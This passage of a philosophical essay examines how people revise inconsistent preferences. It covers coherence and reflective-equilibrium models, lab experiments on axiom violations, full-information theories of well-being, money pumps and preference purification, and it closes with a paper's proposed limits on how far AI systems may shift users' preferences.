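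A planning program with fixed goals could never give a goal less weight, and people do sometimes find that a goal matters less once they see what else depends on it. But the program that revises its goals lowers one only because it fits badly with the winning plan. If Ruth told her parents that she no longer minded missing their weekly visits because she was taking the job anyway, they might reasonably think she was rationalising.

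In the second case, the network has settled on a plan that satisfies links with a total weight of 0.6, although the other plan would satisfy 0.7. No small change improves it, so the program stops there. The program updates everything together rather than examining conflicts in order, but its answer can depend on where it starts. Thagard and Verbeurgt also describe a simpler method that accepts or rejects each element before looking at the next. They find that its result depends heavily on the order, and suggest that people with limited attention and memory may reason in much this way. Checking every way of dividing the elements into accepted and rejected would avoid both problems, but 100 elements can be divided in more than 10³⁰ ways.

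The model also has trouble with the circle of three preferences, where any two are compatible but all three together are not. Thagard and Verbeurgt acknowledge that their definition covers only conflicts between pairs. One could still put a negative link between each pair, but Ruth would then satisfy two of the three links whether she rejected one preference or two, so the links wouldn't discourage her from giving up more than she needs to. Extra support for the more important preferences would solve this, but she would have to rank the preferences beforehand.

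Alternatively, one could leave out Ruth's preferences and link all three options to her goals. Each option would then get a numerical activation, and a ranking by number can't be circular. This may be the more sensible use of the model, but it requires Ruth to supply her goals, their priorities and the strength of every link, and it ignores the three comparisons she started with.

### Preferences and the principles behind them

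Ruth might also look for a principle that explains most of her preferences and give up the one that doesn't fit. Philosophers call this mutual adjustment between particular judgements and general principles "reflective equilibrium". *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) gives a formal model of it.

Their agent has a set of commitments, which are sentences it accepts, and a theory, which is a set of principles. The model scores each combination on three things:

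- account: how closely the commitments match what the theory implies
- systematicity: how much the theory implies with how few principles
- faithfulness: how many of its initial commitments the agent has kept

The total score is a weighted sum, with weights of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.1 in the main examples. The agent picks the theory that scores best given its current commitments, then the commitments that score best given that theory, and repeats these steps until neither changes. In one example the agent accepts four sentences, one of which contradicts another. A single principle implies three of them, so the agent adopts the principle and gives up the fourth.

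Beisbart and colleagues apply the model to beliefs, such as when it is permissible to sacrifice one person to save five. To cover preferences, it would need sentences such as "rather A than B" and arguments that express transitivity. Ruth could then start with her circular preferences, because an agent in the model can't accept both a sentence and its direct negation but can accept less obvious contradictions. If the model contained only her three preferences, the three repairs would get the same score, and the model would select one at random.

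We can now add the principle of preferring the option that pays more. The new job pays best and the leave pays nothing, so the principle implies A over B and B over C, and contradicts Ruth's preference for C over A. With the weights above, the model ranks the options A, B, C and adds the principle to Ruth's commitments, because it is simple and agrees with two of her three preferences. It does this even though Ruth never said that she cared about pay.

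This would be reasonable if pay really explained those two preferences, but the model can't distinguish that from coincidence. It also treats all of Ruth's initial preferences as equally firm. Beisbart and colleagues say that one could easily give commitments different weights, and this seems essential for preferences, because otherwise a neat principle could override the one Ruth is surest of.

The order in which Ruth notices her conflicts makes no difference here, because the model compares every possible theory or set of commitments at each step. It can still miss the best combination because it never changes both at once. It reached a best-scoring combination in 95% of 500 runs from random starting commitments, and in 88% of runs when Beisbart and colleagues varied the weights instead. Several combinations can also tie for the best score, which matters if considered preferences are supposed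 to have authority over the person who holds them. Beisbart and colleagues mention that a more realistic agent might change only one commitment at a time, but it could then matter which one it looked at first.

The model also fixes its sentences at the start, so it couldn't have generated Ruth's month in August by itself, and neither could the programs built on defaults.

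## Do people revise their preferences when shown a conflict?

When Savage saw that his answers to Allais's questions violated one of his axioms, he kept the axiom and changed an answer. But he had written the axiom himself, so other people might well respond differently.

In 2010 the economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed using this kind of confrontation as a test, in which behaviour is irrational for a person if they would want to change it after seeing an analysis of it. By this test, Savage's preference for Gamble 4 was irrational for Savage. Someone who heard his reasoning and still preferred Gambles 1 and 4, the same choices Savage had made over lunch, would be choosing rationally.

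This makes what rationality requires an empirical question. To find out whether transitivity is a requirement for some group of people, one has to find members who violate it, explain the violation and see whether they change their choices. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) write in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that education may rescue the standard theory if people change their choices, and that the theory may not be an adequate standard if they persist. The test is rather lenient, because people also pass it if they persist only because they didn't understand the explanation. Gilboa accepts this, but it makes the results harder to interpret.

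Allais had a similar idea in the 1950s and called it the "experimental definition of rationality". Mongin (2017) writes in *Allais Paradox* that Allais thought of people as rational if they choose on full reflection and don't change their minds later, even when facing an opponent. This is close to Gauthier's requirement that preferences be stable under experience and reflection. But Allais decided in advance whom to count as rational, and put his questions mainly to decision theorists. Mongin points out that an experiment could instead include a stage that identifies the rational participants. Gilboa's test goes further and lets each participant judge their own choices.

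### Reading an argument for the other side

In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a pair of choices like Allais's. Those who violated Savage's principle then read an argument for obeying it, and the others read an argument for violating it. Most kept their original choices, but the sample was small and the choices were hypothetical.

Humphrey and Kruse have since repeated the test in two larger studies, published in 2024 and 2025. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) cites both as confirming that violations persist. In the first study, 147 people chose between lotteries for real money. Sixty violated Savage's principle before reading an argument, and 61 did afterwards.

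But the arguments did change people's choices. Of the 60 people who read the case for Savage's principle, 32 began to obey it. Of the 87 who read the case against it, 33 began to violate it. In all, 44% of the participants switched sides, but the total number who obeyed the principle hardly changed because the switches nearly cancelled out.

The arguments also changed which violations people made. Half of the 32 people whom Savage's argument persuaded had originally violated his principle in the opposite way to the pattern Allais defends, by taking the risk in the first choice and playing safe in the second. Humphrey and Kruse knew of no argument for choosing this way. Reflection removed most of these violations but made Allais's pattern more common, and it accounted for 50 of the 61 violations that remained.

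Participants may have switched just to please the experimenter. Humphrey and Kruse doubt this because the argument for Savage persuaded a larger share of its readers than the argument for Allais did. That difference is some evidence against the worry, but people who want to please may also find one argument easier to follow than the other.

### Choosing rules first and lotteries second

In these studies the experimenter supplied the argument. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, instead wanted people to face a conflict between two things they had chosen for themselves. They recruited 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, for an experiment in three parts:

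1. Participants saw rules for choosing between lotteries, illustrated with coloured circles that could stand for any lottery. They decided whether to let each rule choose for them or to make the choice themselves.
2. They made 33 choices between lotteries. Nielsen and Rehbeck took many of these from earlier studies in which people had violated the rules.
3. They saw every conflict between a rule they had selected and their own choices, with a short explanation. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

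Any of these decisions could determine what a participant earned, including the decision to select a rule. The six main rules were:

- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if you choose a lottery from a set of three, also choose it when one of the others is no longer available.
- Stochastic dominance: choose the lottery that gives you the better chance of winning more than any given amount.
- Transitivity: if you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C.
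- Independence: if you choose one lottery over another, make the same choice when a coin toss might replace either of them with the same third lottery.
- Branch independence: if two lotteries have a part in common, don't change your choice when something else replaces that part in both.
- Consistency: if you choose one lottery over another, do so every time.

For example, a participant might choose a 20% chance of $10 over a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $7. If they then choose the 40% chance of $6 once the $7 lottery is removed, they violate the first rule.

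Between 82% and 90% of participants selected each rule. But those who selected a rule violated it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. As Broome would expect, accepting a requirement was not enough to make people meet it.

The participants had 468 conflicts to deal with. The table gives the percentage of conflicts that they handled in each way:

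| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78 | 2 | 19 | 2 |
| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 29 | 21 | 49 | 1 |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66 | 5 | 17 | 12 |
| Independence | 96 | 34 | 16 | 47 | 3 |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55 | 0 | 41 | 5 |
| Consistency | 52 | 79 | 0 | 13 | 8 |
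| All six | 468 | 47 | 13 | 37 | 3 |

When participants resolved a conflict between a rule and their choices, they changed the choices to fit the rule almost four times out of five. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that these people regarded their original choices as mistakes.

Participants left more than a third of the conflicts unresolved, probably in part because some of them were tired. The share was 31% the first time they could revise their choices for a given rule and 40% the last time, though this difference could be due to chance. In another version of the experiment, where choosing without a rule cost $1, the share rose from 33% to 65%, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

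Nielsen and Rehbeck also mention that people may like a rule in general and still want exceptions. Ruth was in a similar position when she preferred both the new job and the weekly visits, other things being equal. But the instructions told participants not to select a rule if it would sometimes deny them their favourite option. Anyone who wanted exceptions should therefore not have selected the rule, or should have dropped it when an exception came up.

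### Did people revise because the rules were good?

Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested whether people would change their choices to fit any rule an experimenter showed them. They offered participants the opposite of each rule, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, choose C over A". On average, only 11% of participants selected these opposite rules. When one conflicted with their choices, those participants changed the choices in 20% of cases and dropped the rule in 35%. So participants generally seem to have paid attention to what the rules required.

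Nielsen and Rehbeck got less encouraging results when they tested independence online with 500 people. Participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its opposite in 31%. Since the two rates were the same, participants were probably not responding to the merits of either rule.

The online participants also answered ten questions that measure how well people reflect before answering. When their choices conflicted with independence, those who scored below average changed the choices in 36% of cases and dropped the rule in 17%. Those who scored above average changed the choices about as often as they dropped the rule (27% and 30%). People who dropped the rule took 41 seconds before their first click, compared with 28 for those who changed their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that these correlations are hard to interpret. Still, if considered preferences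 come from careful thought, it matters that the more reflective participants were no more likely to side with the rule.

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data. They objected that Nielsen and Rehbeck had treated the conflicts as independent, although a single participant could face as many as 22. They also objected that dominance counted for much more than branch independence because more of the lotteries tested it. After correcting for these problems as far as they could, they compared each rule with its opposite. Participants revised their choices significantly more often in favour of the rule only for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives.

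They then ran a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people in the United States. Participants who had selected the rule and violated it corrected 21% of their violations by changing their choices, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. This confirms the effect, but it is much weaker than in the original laboratory data, where the figures were 71% and 17%. About half of the new participants had also selected the opposite rule, so many may not have understood the rules or paid attention to them.

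Bayle and colleagues suggest that people who violate independence are rejecting the rule, as Slovic and Tversky's results also seemed to show. They also suggest that some rules are too complicated for people to tell when they have violated them. These explanations conflict, because people can't be said to reject a rule if they don't realise they are breaking it.

The second explanation seems right, at least for dominance. Dominance was the most popular rule in the laboratory, and it is hard to see why anyone would want a lottery with a worse chance of every good prize. Yet participants left almost half of their conflicts with the rule unresolved. Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum (2025) also report in *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training* that people keep violating dominance after training.

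We have too little evidence about some rules. Participants who violated consistency changed their choices 79% of the time and never merely dropped the rule. Bayle and colleagues found no significant effect for consistency, but they acknowledge that they had only seven conflicts with the opposite rule for comparison. Savage's own case falls under branch independence, as his table of tickets shows. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested that rule with a single question and observed only 22 conflicts, so their laboratory results are weak evidence about whether people would follow Savage.

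### Reasons for going in a circle

Nielsen and Rehbeck presented the rules without giving any reason to violate them. Herweg and colleagues chose lotteries for which people might have such a reason. In the following three, a random number from 1 to 100 determines the prize:

| | 1–40 | 41–70 | 71–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Lottery 2 | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Lottery 3 | €9 | €9 | €9 |

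Suppose someone compares these lotteries in pairs and wants above all to avoid regret. They choose Lottery 2 over Lottery 1 because they would hate to win €5 when they could have had €14. They choose Lottery 3 over Lottery 2 to avoid winning €3 when they could have had €9. But they choose Lottery 1 over Lottery 3 to avoid winning €9 when they could have had €24. When Loomes, Starmer and Sugden offered 100 people a version of these lotteries in 1991, 21 of them made this cycle of choices.

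As with the fruit, one could remove the circle by redescribing the outcomes, so that "€9 when I could have had €24" differs from €9 alone. Broome's rule allows this only if regret is a good reason for choosing, and explaining transitivity to these people doesn't show whether it is.

Herweg and colleagues ran their experiment with 349 people in Bonn. They left out the opposite rules, because these may have made the ordinary ones look better by comparison. They also let everyone reconsider both the rules and their choices, even when the two didn't conflict. Most participants saw what each lottery paid for every number, so they could tell what they might regret.

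Far fewer of them wanted to follow the rules. Of the 237 people who saw this information, 83% selected dominance, 68% transitivity, 54% consistency and 40% branch independence. Consistency here meant the reduction principle, under which only the chances of the prizes matter.

Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the participant changed the choices to fit the rule and endorsed the rule at the end. They counted it as intentional if the participant kept violating the rule and didn't endorse it. About 70% of violations that fit either description were intentional. The share was 45% for dominance, 73% for transitivity, 75% for consistency and 91% for branch independence. *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes*, presented in 2023, appears to describe an earlier stage of the same research, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence.

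### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from which participants the researchers counted. Most of the violations that Herweg and colleagues call intentional were by people who had never selected the rule they violated, and Nielsen and Rehbeck excluded such people. When Herweg and colleagues excluded them too, the share of intentional violations fell by about 30 percentage points for each rule, to 13% for dominance, a little under half for transitivity and consistency, and 63% for branch independence.

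Which group to count depends on the question. Gilboa's test applies to everyone who violates a rule, including people who never wanted to follow it. But Ruth's own preferences conflict, so the people most like her are those who selected a rule and then violated it. Someone who has intransitive preferences but never cared about transitivity may see nothing to resolve.

The way experimenters display the lotteries also matters, though apparently in a more limited way. Herweg and colleagues offered one lottery with a 20% chance of €30 and a 42% chance of €9, and another with a 20% chance of €30 and a 38% chance of €9. The first is obviously better when the prizes and chances are listed like this, and none of the 112 people who saw such lists violated dominance. Other displays showed which numbers won each prize. In these, the second lottery paid €30 on the numbers from 81 to 100, where the first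 paid nothing, which gave people a reason to fear regret. With these displays, 52% of participants violated dominance at least once. For the other three rules, most clear-cut violations were intentional whether or not participants could see which numbers won.

Bayle and colleagues point to the lotteries that Nielsen and Rehbeck chose for testing transitivity. In two of the three sets, one lottery was clearly better than the others, so anyone who chose in a circle had probably made a mistake, which people readily correct. The circle among the three lotteries above is different because there is a reason for each choice.

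It probably also matters whether people first meet a rule in the abstract or in a particular case. Transitivity looks almost undeniable when coloured circles stand for the lotteries, because nothing about a blue circle could make anyone regret not choosing it. Humphrey and Kruse instead discussed the choices people had actually made, and some of their participants read a reason for breaking Savage's principle. Each participant read only one argument, but in a related experiment, Kruse found that people were about as likely to switch after reading arguments for both sides.

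Herweg and colleagues report that in other studies, where people could reconsider their choices without being shown a rule or argument, the choices generally became more consistent with expected utility theory. So people seem to correct some of their inconsistencies without being told what consistency requires. In their own experiment, however, Herweg and colleagues found more intentional violations than Nielsen and Rehbeck had, even when they counted only people who had selected the rule. They had changed several parts of Nielsen and Rehbeck's design at once, so it is still unclear how much of the difference was due to the lotteries, the missing opposite rules or the new way of revising.

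I think the evidence suggests that people who want to follow a simple rule often change their choices when they see that they have broken it by accident. They seem much less likely to change choices they had a reason for, and a good argument against the rule can lead them to break it deliberately.

### Do people revise preferences by drawing consequences?

Most of these experiments test whether people obey axioms about lotteries. The experimenter states every prize and probability, so participants don't have to search their memories for collateral beliefs the way Ruth did. Few experiments test whether people give up a preference after working out what they believe it would lead to.

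Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball's survey about investing retirement savings is a little closer to Ruth's case. They asked people the same question in different forms, showed them where their answers disagreed and let them reconsider, without stating the axiom those answers violated. On average, people brought their answers into line with the axiom. The subject was familiar and important, but people were still removing differences between answers to equivalent questions, whereas Ruth's two preferences concern different things and are connected only by her beliefs.

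In 1960 the psychologist William McGuire asked students how likely they thought various statements were, including the premises and conclusions of simple arguments. When he asked them again a week later, their answers were more consistent. He called this the Socratic effect because asking questions was enough to produce it. Something similar may happen when a person thinks about two conflicting preferences together. McGuire's result supports the idea that people can make their beliefs more consistent by calling them to mind, but it doesn't show that their preferences then change to match.

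In 2004, Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak asked people to choose between two job offers and to rate features of the jobs, such as salary and commute, both before and during the decision. As people came to favour one job, they rated its features higher and the other job's features lower. The ratings began to shift before people committed to a choice. Thagard's program treated Ruth's weekly visits in much the same way.

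This is a problem for Brandom's fourth step, in which Ruth judges the consequences of the new job by her other preferences. If she is already leaning towards the job, she may start to mind the monthly visits less, and may then accept consequences she would have rejected a week earlier. She could partly guard against this by writing down, before she reads the offer, how much the weekly visits matter to her.

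## Is there one set of considered preferences, and why should it have authority?

Suppose Ruth takes that precaution. She writes down how much the weekly visits matter to her, reads the offer, thinks it through and decides to stay. If she had thought it through differently but just as carefully, she might have decided to leave. Even if every careful way of thinking led her to stay, she might wake up on Monday wanting the other job and ask why her earlier conclusion should count for more than that wish. Whether reflection would lead a person to a single set of preferences is a separate question from whether those preferences should guide what the person does, or determine what is good for them.

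### The same person, different results

Ruth plans to spend one weekend in the new town and another looking after her father before deciding. If she goes to the town first and makes a friend there, she may spend the second weekend working out how often she could travel back. If she goes to her father first, she may walk round the harbour thinking about how far away he is. She makes the same two visits either way, but their order may well affect which preferences she ends up with.

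Some evidence supports this kind of effect. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a paper about how AI systems influence what people want, reviews research finding that people often come to value an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it, especially if their first preference was weak or uncertain. Those are the preferences people have most reason to deliberate about, so an early, tentative answer can become a considered preference.

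The description of the options matters too. In 1990 Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug and asked at what prices they would sell it. The median value was $3.12 for the first group and $7.12 for the second, though both groups could go home with the same things. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, point out that the gap looks irrational but doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. Savage could resolve his own conflict only because he already approved of one way of describing the gambles.

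The result can also depend on when a person stops deliberating. Bradley would have gone to the seaside if he had stopped before he considered what his friends had heard on the radio. A rule such as "stop when more thought isn't worth the effort" doesn't remove the problem, because Ruth could examine her judgement of what is worth the effort, and she would have to stop that examination somewhere too.

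### What a fully informed person would want

Some philosophers have tried to remove these accidents by asking what people would want if they knew everything relevant. Richard Brandt proposed such a theory in 1979, and Peter Railton proposed another in 1986. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, also counts Gauthier among the supporters of this approach, although Gauthier's "experience and reflection" seems to require much less than full information.

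Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, builds up the theory in stages:

1. Something is good for a person if they want it. This fails for someone who wants a strong drug and doesn't know what it will do to them.
2. Something is good for a person if they would want it once they had full information about it. But they might not understand the information, or might not know what the thing would be like for them.
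3. Something is good for a person if they would want it after also experiencing every life open to them, with the ability to understand it all and to reason well about means. But this informed self could be a very different person. If an uneducated labourer's informed self has learned to love mathematics, its wish to work on a hard theorem has little to do with what is good for the labourer.
4. Something is good for a person if their informed self, thinking about the person's actual situation, would want them to want it. This is Railton's version. The mathematician can now want something else for the labourer.

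Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable. The informed self has to know what each possible life is like, and may be unable to learn this without living them. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of Sobel's argument on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes two ways the informed self could live them. It could live the lives one after another and remember them all. But someone who remembers forty other lives can't find out what moving to a strange town would be like for Ruth, who has lived only one. Or it could forget each life before starting the next. Each verdict would then come from someone who knew only one life, and if the verdicts conflicted, the informed self would still need a way to combine them.

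According to the summary, Sobel expects too much, because people compare things imperfectly all the time and an adviser who sometimes made mistakes could still be useful. That is true if the adviser's job is to find out what is good for Ruth, but in Railton's theory the adviser's wishes *make* something good for her. So although the adviser could misremember a life, it is hard to see how they could be wrong about its value.

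Connie Rosati raised a related difficulty in 1995. Someone can easily compare liquorice and peach ice cream, because eating one doesn't change their taste for the other. Comparing a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of resolute obtuseness is harder, because fully appreciating either one requires already being a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both might have no stable character left from which to prefer one. Norlin (1995), reviewing the paper, doubts that Rosati has shown such an adviser to be impossible. He also notes that her arguments don't apply to a more modest theory, in which the adviser knows only what the person is capable of knowing. But that theory brings back the problem of where to stop, since what Ruth is capable of knowing depends on how long she has and whom she asks.

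Even full information might not determine what an adviser would recommend. Shemmer imagines an informed self who converts to a religion, where the information permits the conversion but does not require it. The same person could reasonably have remained an unbeliever with that information, and would then have wanted something quite different for their actual self.

### What the results can still exclude

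Reflection can be useful without having a single result. In the comments on *Against utilitarianism*, one reader suggests that if some well-informed versions of a person favour one life and others favour another, the two lives may be incomparable. A theory of what is good for people doesn't have to rank every pair of lives, just as a definition of baldness doesn't have to classify every head as bald or not bald.

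Ruth had three ways to repair her circle of preferences among the new job (A), her present job (B) and the unpaid leave (C). They gave her the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Suppose we add a fourth option, resigning tomorrow with nothing else arranged, which she would put last however long she thought about it. Only three of the 24 possible rankings of the four options remain. If more thought rules out the one that starts C, A, B, both remaining rankings put her present job above the leave. She can then rule out the leave, even though she hasn't decided whether to take the new job.

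Similarly, someone whose valuation of the mug moves between $3.12 and $7.12 would choose $10 over the mug and the mug over $2, however an experimenter put the question. Their preference is unsettled only for prices between those two valuations.

The range of preferences Ruth could reach through reflection depends on which processes count as reflection. Hypnosis or a year in a cult can produce stable preferences. If these count, almost any ranking is a possible result, and the possible results will agree on very little. To exclude hypnosis and cults, Ruth needs a standard for good reflection.

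### Whose standard?

Murray (1998) argues in *Unconsidered preferences* that contractarians such as Gauthier, who base morality on considered preferences, face a dilemma about the standard for calling a preference considered. If the standard comes from outside the agent's own estimation, the agent may not care about meeting it, and a morality built on it will not motivate them. Philosophers might also approve only the motives that suit the morality they want. If the standard is the agent's own, Murray thinks a considered preference can only be one the agent has now, whether or not it would survive reflection, so the word "considered" adds nothing.

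The second half of the dilemma is hasty, because people's own standards can count against what they want at the moment, as Ruth's did when the brochure made her forget her parents. Someone about to drink wine they don't know is poisoned already wants to live, so no outside authority is needed to fault their preference for the wine. Gauthier can therefore say that experience and reflection serve concerns people already have.

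This won't work for everyone. A man might agree to proposals on impulse, know that he usually regrets it by the evening, and have no wish to think about whether to change. For him, Gauthier's standard does come from outside, and the first half of Murray's dilemma applies. Gauthier allows people to disregard their own future if they have reflected on it, but he requires the reflection. He needs to defend that difference, and it is not clear that a subjective theory of value can help him do so.

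Brandom instead bases his standard on the commitments people make by stating a preference. They are committed to its consequences whether or not they notice them, so the standard doesn't depend on what they think, though they made themselves subject to it by speaking. Nobody is entitled to two incompatible commitments, so the standard rules out some combinations of preferences. But it is weak, since someone whose preferences are dreadful but compatible will meet it. Motivation is also still a problem. Brandom doesn't think a reason has to move the person who has it, so he can accept that a smoker might agree with every step of an argument for quitting and still smoke. Murray can't accept this, because he wants a morality that people have some motive to follow.

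Railton's informed adviser is another outside standard, and Rosati objects to it on similar grounds. A person without empathy may not care what an empathetic version of herself would want for her. In Norlin's comparison, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed self wants her to. But Rosati allows that the adviser could have authority by addressing the concerns that made the person look for advice.

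David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks desires create value should idealise them at all. We charge a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, the watch would always be right, and there would be no point in charging it. Similarly, if Ruth's wanting something makes it good for her, it is unclear why her wants should need improving. Sobel answers in his 2009 paper that more information gives people a more accurate idea of what they are choosing. Someone who wants to find their favourite ice cream will rinse their mouth between flavours, even if they don't believe that one flavour is objectively best. This seems a good answer, and even Murray's agents might accept it, because people who want something generally care what it is really like.

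### Why be coherent?

Sobel's answer gives Ruth a reason to learn more about her options, but not to get rid of her circle. She could know exactly what the two jobs and the leave would be like and still prefer each of them to one of the others. The usual argument for getting rid of the circle is the money pump, in which the person with circular preferences about fruit pays to swap a peach for a pear, the pear for an apple and the apple for a peach, and ends up with the peach again but three cents poorer. They would rather have the peach and the three cents, so they have done badly by their own preferences. They knew about all the offers beforehand, so the fault must lie in their preferences rather than in ignorance or bad luck.

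Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, traces the money-pump argument to Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes. The argument doesn't require a swindler. Dougherty (2014), in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, makes the seller a kindly old man who wants people to have the ice cream they like and charges only a token fee. His customer still ends up poorer and no better off in any other way.

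People can escape this version by looking ahead. Suppose the seller will offer the three swaps in order and leave at the first refusal. A buyer who accepts the apple at the second offer will then swap it for a peach. They prefer their pear to a peach, so they will refuse the apple. At the first offer, they are therefore choosing between a peach and a pear they will keep, so they pay one cent for the pear and stop. *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz, 2001) describes cleverer sequences of offers in which the same foresight leads the buyer to defeat their own purposes.

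Cubitt and Sugden (2001), in *On money pumps*, make a more basic objection. They prove that behaviour can violate all the standard consistency conditions and still be safe from money pumps. Infante and colleagues give the example of a person who never swaps anything. This person turns down a pear when holding an apple, and an apple when holding a pear. They aren't indifferent, since they would also turn down a pear with a dollar attached. No ranking of the fruit fits these choices, but nobody can extract money from this person through trades. Refusing every offer is obviously a poor way to live, but Cubitt and Sugden show that inconsistent behaviour can be safe even if it also meets a condition they call "maximal opportunism". They need two more conditions to recover an ordinary ranking.

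The risk of losing money gives Ruth a reason to be careful about swaps, but she can be careful without changing her preferences. That doesn't make her circular preferences harmless. Levy points to people who avoid exploitation while their preferences remain irrational, which suggests that exploitation was never what was wrong with the preferences. The problem is that Ruth has to choose and her preferences can't justify any choice, because whichever of the three options she takes, she prefers another she could have had. This gives her a reason to sort out her preferences among the options in front of her, but not much of a reason to have a complete and transitive ranking of everything.

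### A rational agent inside?

Many economists assume that people already have coherent preferences, hidden beneath their errors. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein discuss a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter. They want the manager to arrange the food so that customers are better off by their own judgement. Thaler and Sunstein regard a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Hausman defends a similar idea, which he calls purifying preferences. Infante and colleagues object that this approach treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that nobody has explained how this inner agent reasons.

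They imagine Joe, who takes cream cake or fruit depending on which is at the front, and SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe but has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts make one option better, he will choose it wherever it is. But they may not, and then he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whatever is at the front, as Joe does. SuperReasoner could invent a preference to satisfy someone who insists that a rational agent must have one, but it would be odd to say that Joe had it all along.

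Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker proposed a statistical way of purifying preferences in 2001. In their example, a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The doctor fits a model in which people give some probabilities too much weight, and replaces those weights with the true probabilities. Infante and colleagues apply this method to Savage's four gambles. In the model, people choose as he did at lunch because the step from a 99% chance of a fortune to certainty feels bigger than the step from 10% to 11%. The method treats this as an error about probabilities. But Allais had told Savage the probabilities, and anyone who makes these choices could state the probabilities correctly, so they have no false beliefs about them even though they choose as if they did.

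Infante and colleagues accept that a doctor may need a tidy model of a patient's preferences, much as an official may have to enter a single address for someone with two homes. They object only to the claim that the tidy preferences were in the patient's mind. They also accept that some choices are plain mistakes, such as buying electricity from one supplier when another sells the same electricity for less.

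*The econ within or the econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how people reach their attitudes, from structural rationality, which concerns whether those attitudes fit together. If purified preferences only have to be structurally rational, economists don't need to assume that an inner agent reasoned its way to them. This answers the psychological objection, but makes it more pressing to explain why fitting together should give preferences any authority.

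Other economists look for flawed choices without trying to reconstruct a full set of preferences. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable*, call a choice improvable if a planner who had the same information, knew the person's objectives and could optimise perfectly would choose differently. An improvable choice isn't always a mistake, because a rough shortcut may save enough effort to be worth using. If economists find that someone misunderstood their options when making a choice, they can disregard that choice without claiming that all the person's other choices are sound. In an earlier version of this approach, Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed respecting the preferences that stay the same under different descriptions and leaving the rest open, as we did with the mug. Thoma (2020), who accepts much of the case against purification, thinks their approach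 survives it.

Identifying improvable choices turns out to be hard. Bernheim and colleagues ran experiments with more than 4,000 people, partly to find out whether caution about small gambles is an error. They tried three methods:

- Checking whether people understood their options gave no sign that the caution was an error. But in tasks without risk, where errors were easy to identify, this method missed many of them.
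- Looking for the same pattern in riskless tasks, where it would clearly be wrong, suggested that the caution *was* an error.
- Asking people how confident they were suggested that the *lack* of caution was an error. But many people reported low confidence only because they didn't know whether they would win.

Bernheim and colleagues also doubt that evidence could ever prove that someone should have had different objectives if they understood their options and chose well by the objectives they had. Their approach can correct the person with the poisoned wine, but it can't guide Ruth any further once she understands both jobs.

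### Approval before and after

Ruth's objectives may change as well. If she moves, makes friends and learns to sail, she will probably be glad in ten years that she went, but if she stays, she may be just as glad that she stayed. The option she endorses in ten years may therefore depend on which one she chooses now.

Kanwal and Tran face this problem because they want to limit how AI systems change what their users want. One of their conditions, which they call reflective endorsement, is:

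D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

- τ is everything that happened, including how the person's preferences developed.
- θ_T stands for the person's preferences at time T, when the evaluation takes place.
- D measures how strongly the person, at that time, would prefer some readily available alternative to what happened.
- ε is the amount of dissatisfaction to tolerate.

The condition allows for people who dislike practising the piano and are later grateful for it. But the system may have produced the preferences that the person uses to judge it. Kanwal and Tran give the example of a service that recommends short, exciting videos until its users lose interest in anything longer. If the service has changed a user completely, the user will be delighted with it and D will be zero. If it has changed them only halfway, they may miss reading books, and D will be higher. The condition by itself therefore favours the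 more thorough manipulation. MacIntosh's prisoners approved of their new preferences for the same reason, since a process that makes people want its results will usually make them approve of the process too.

Kanwal and Tran therefore add other conditions, including a limit on influence. They compare the person's preferences under the system with the preferences that person would have had under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. Suppose a user's interest in long books, on a scale from 0 to 1, would have been 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 over three months without the service, and is 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 with it. The differences are 0, 0.3 and 0.5, which add up to 0.8. If the limit is 0.4, the service exceeds it, however happy the user is in the third month.

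The limit depends heavily on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest the right comparison for an educational system might be a human tutor, since a good teacher changes people a great deal. They also admit that minimal intervention is a poor baseline for someone who is already addicted. Measuring how far a person's preferences have moved doesn't show whether the change was an improvement.

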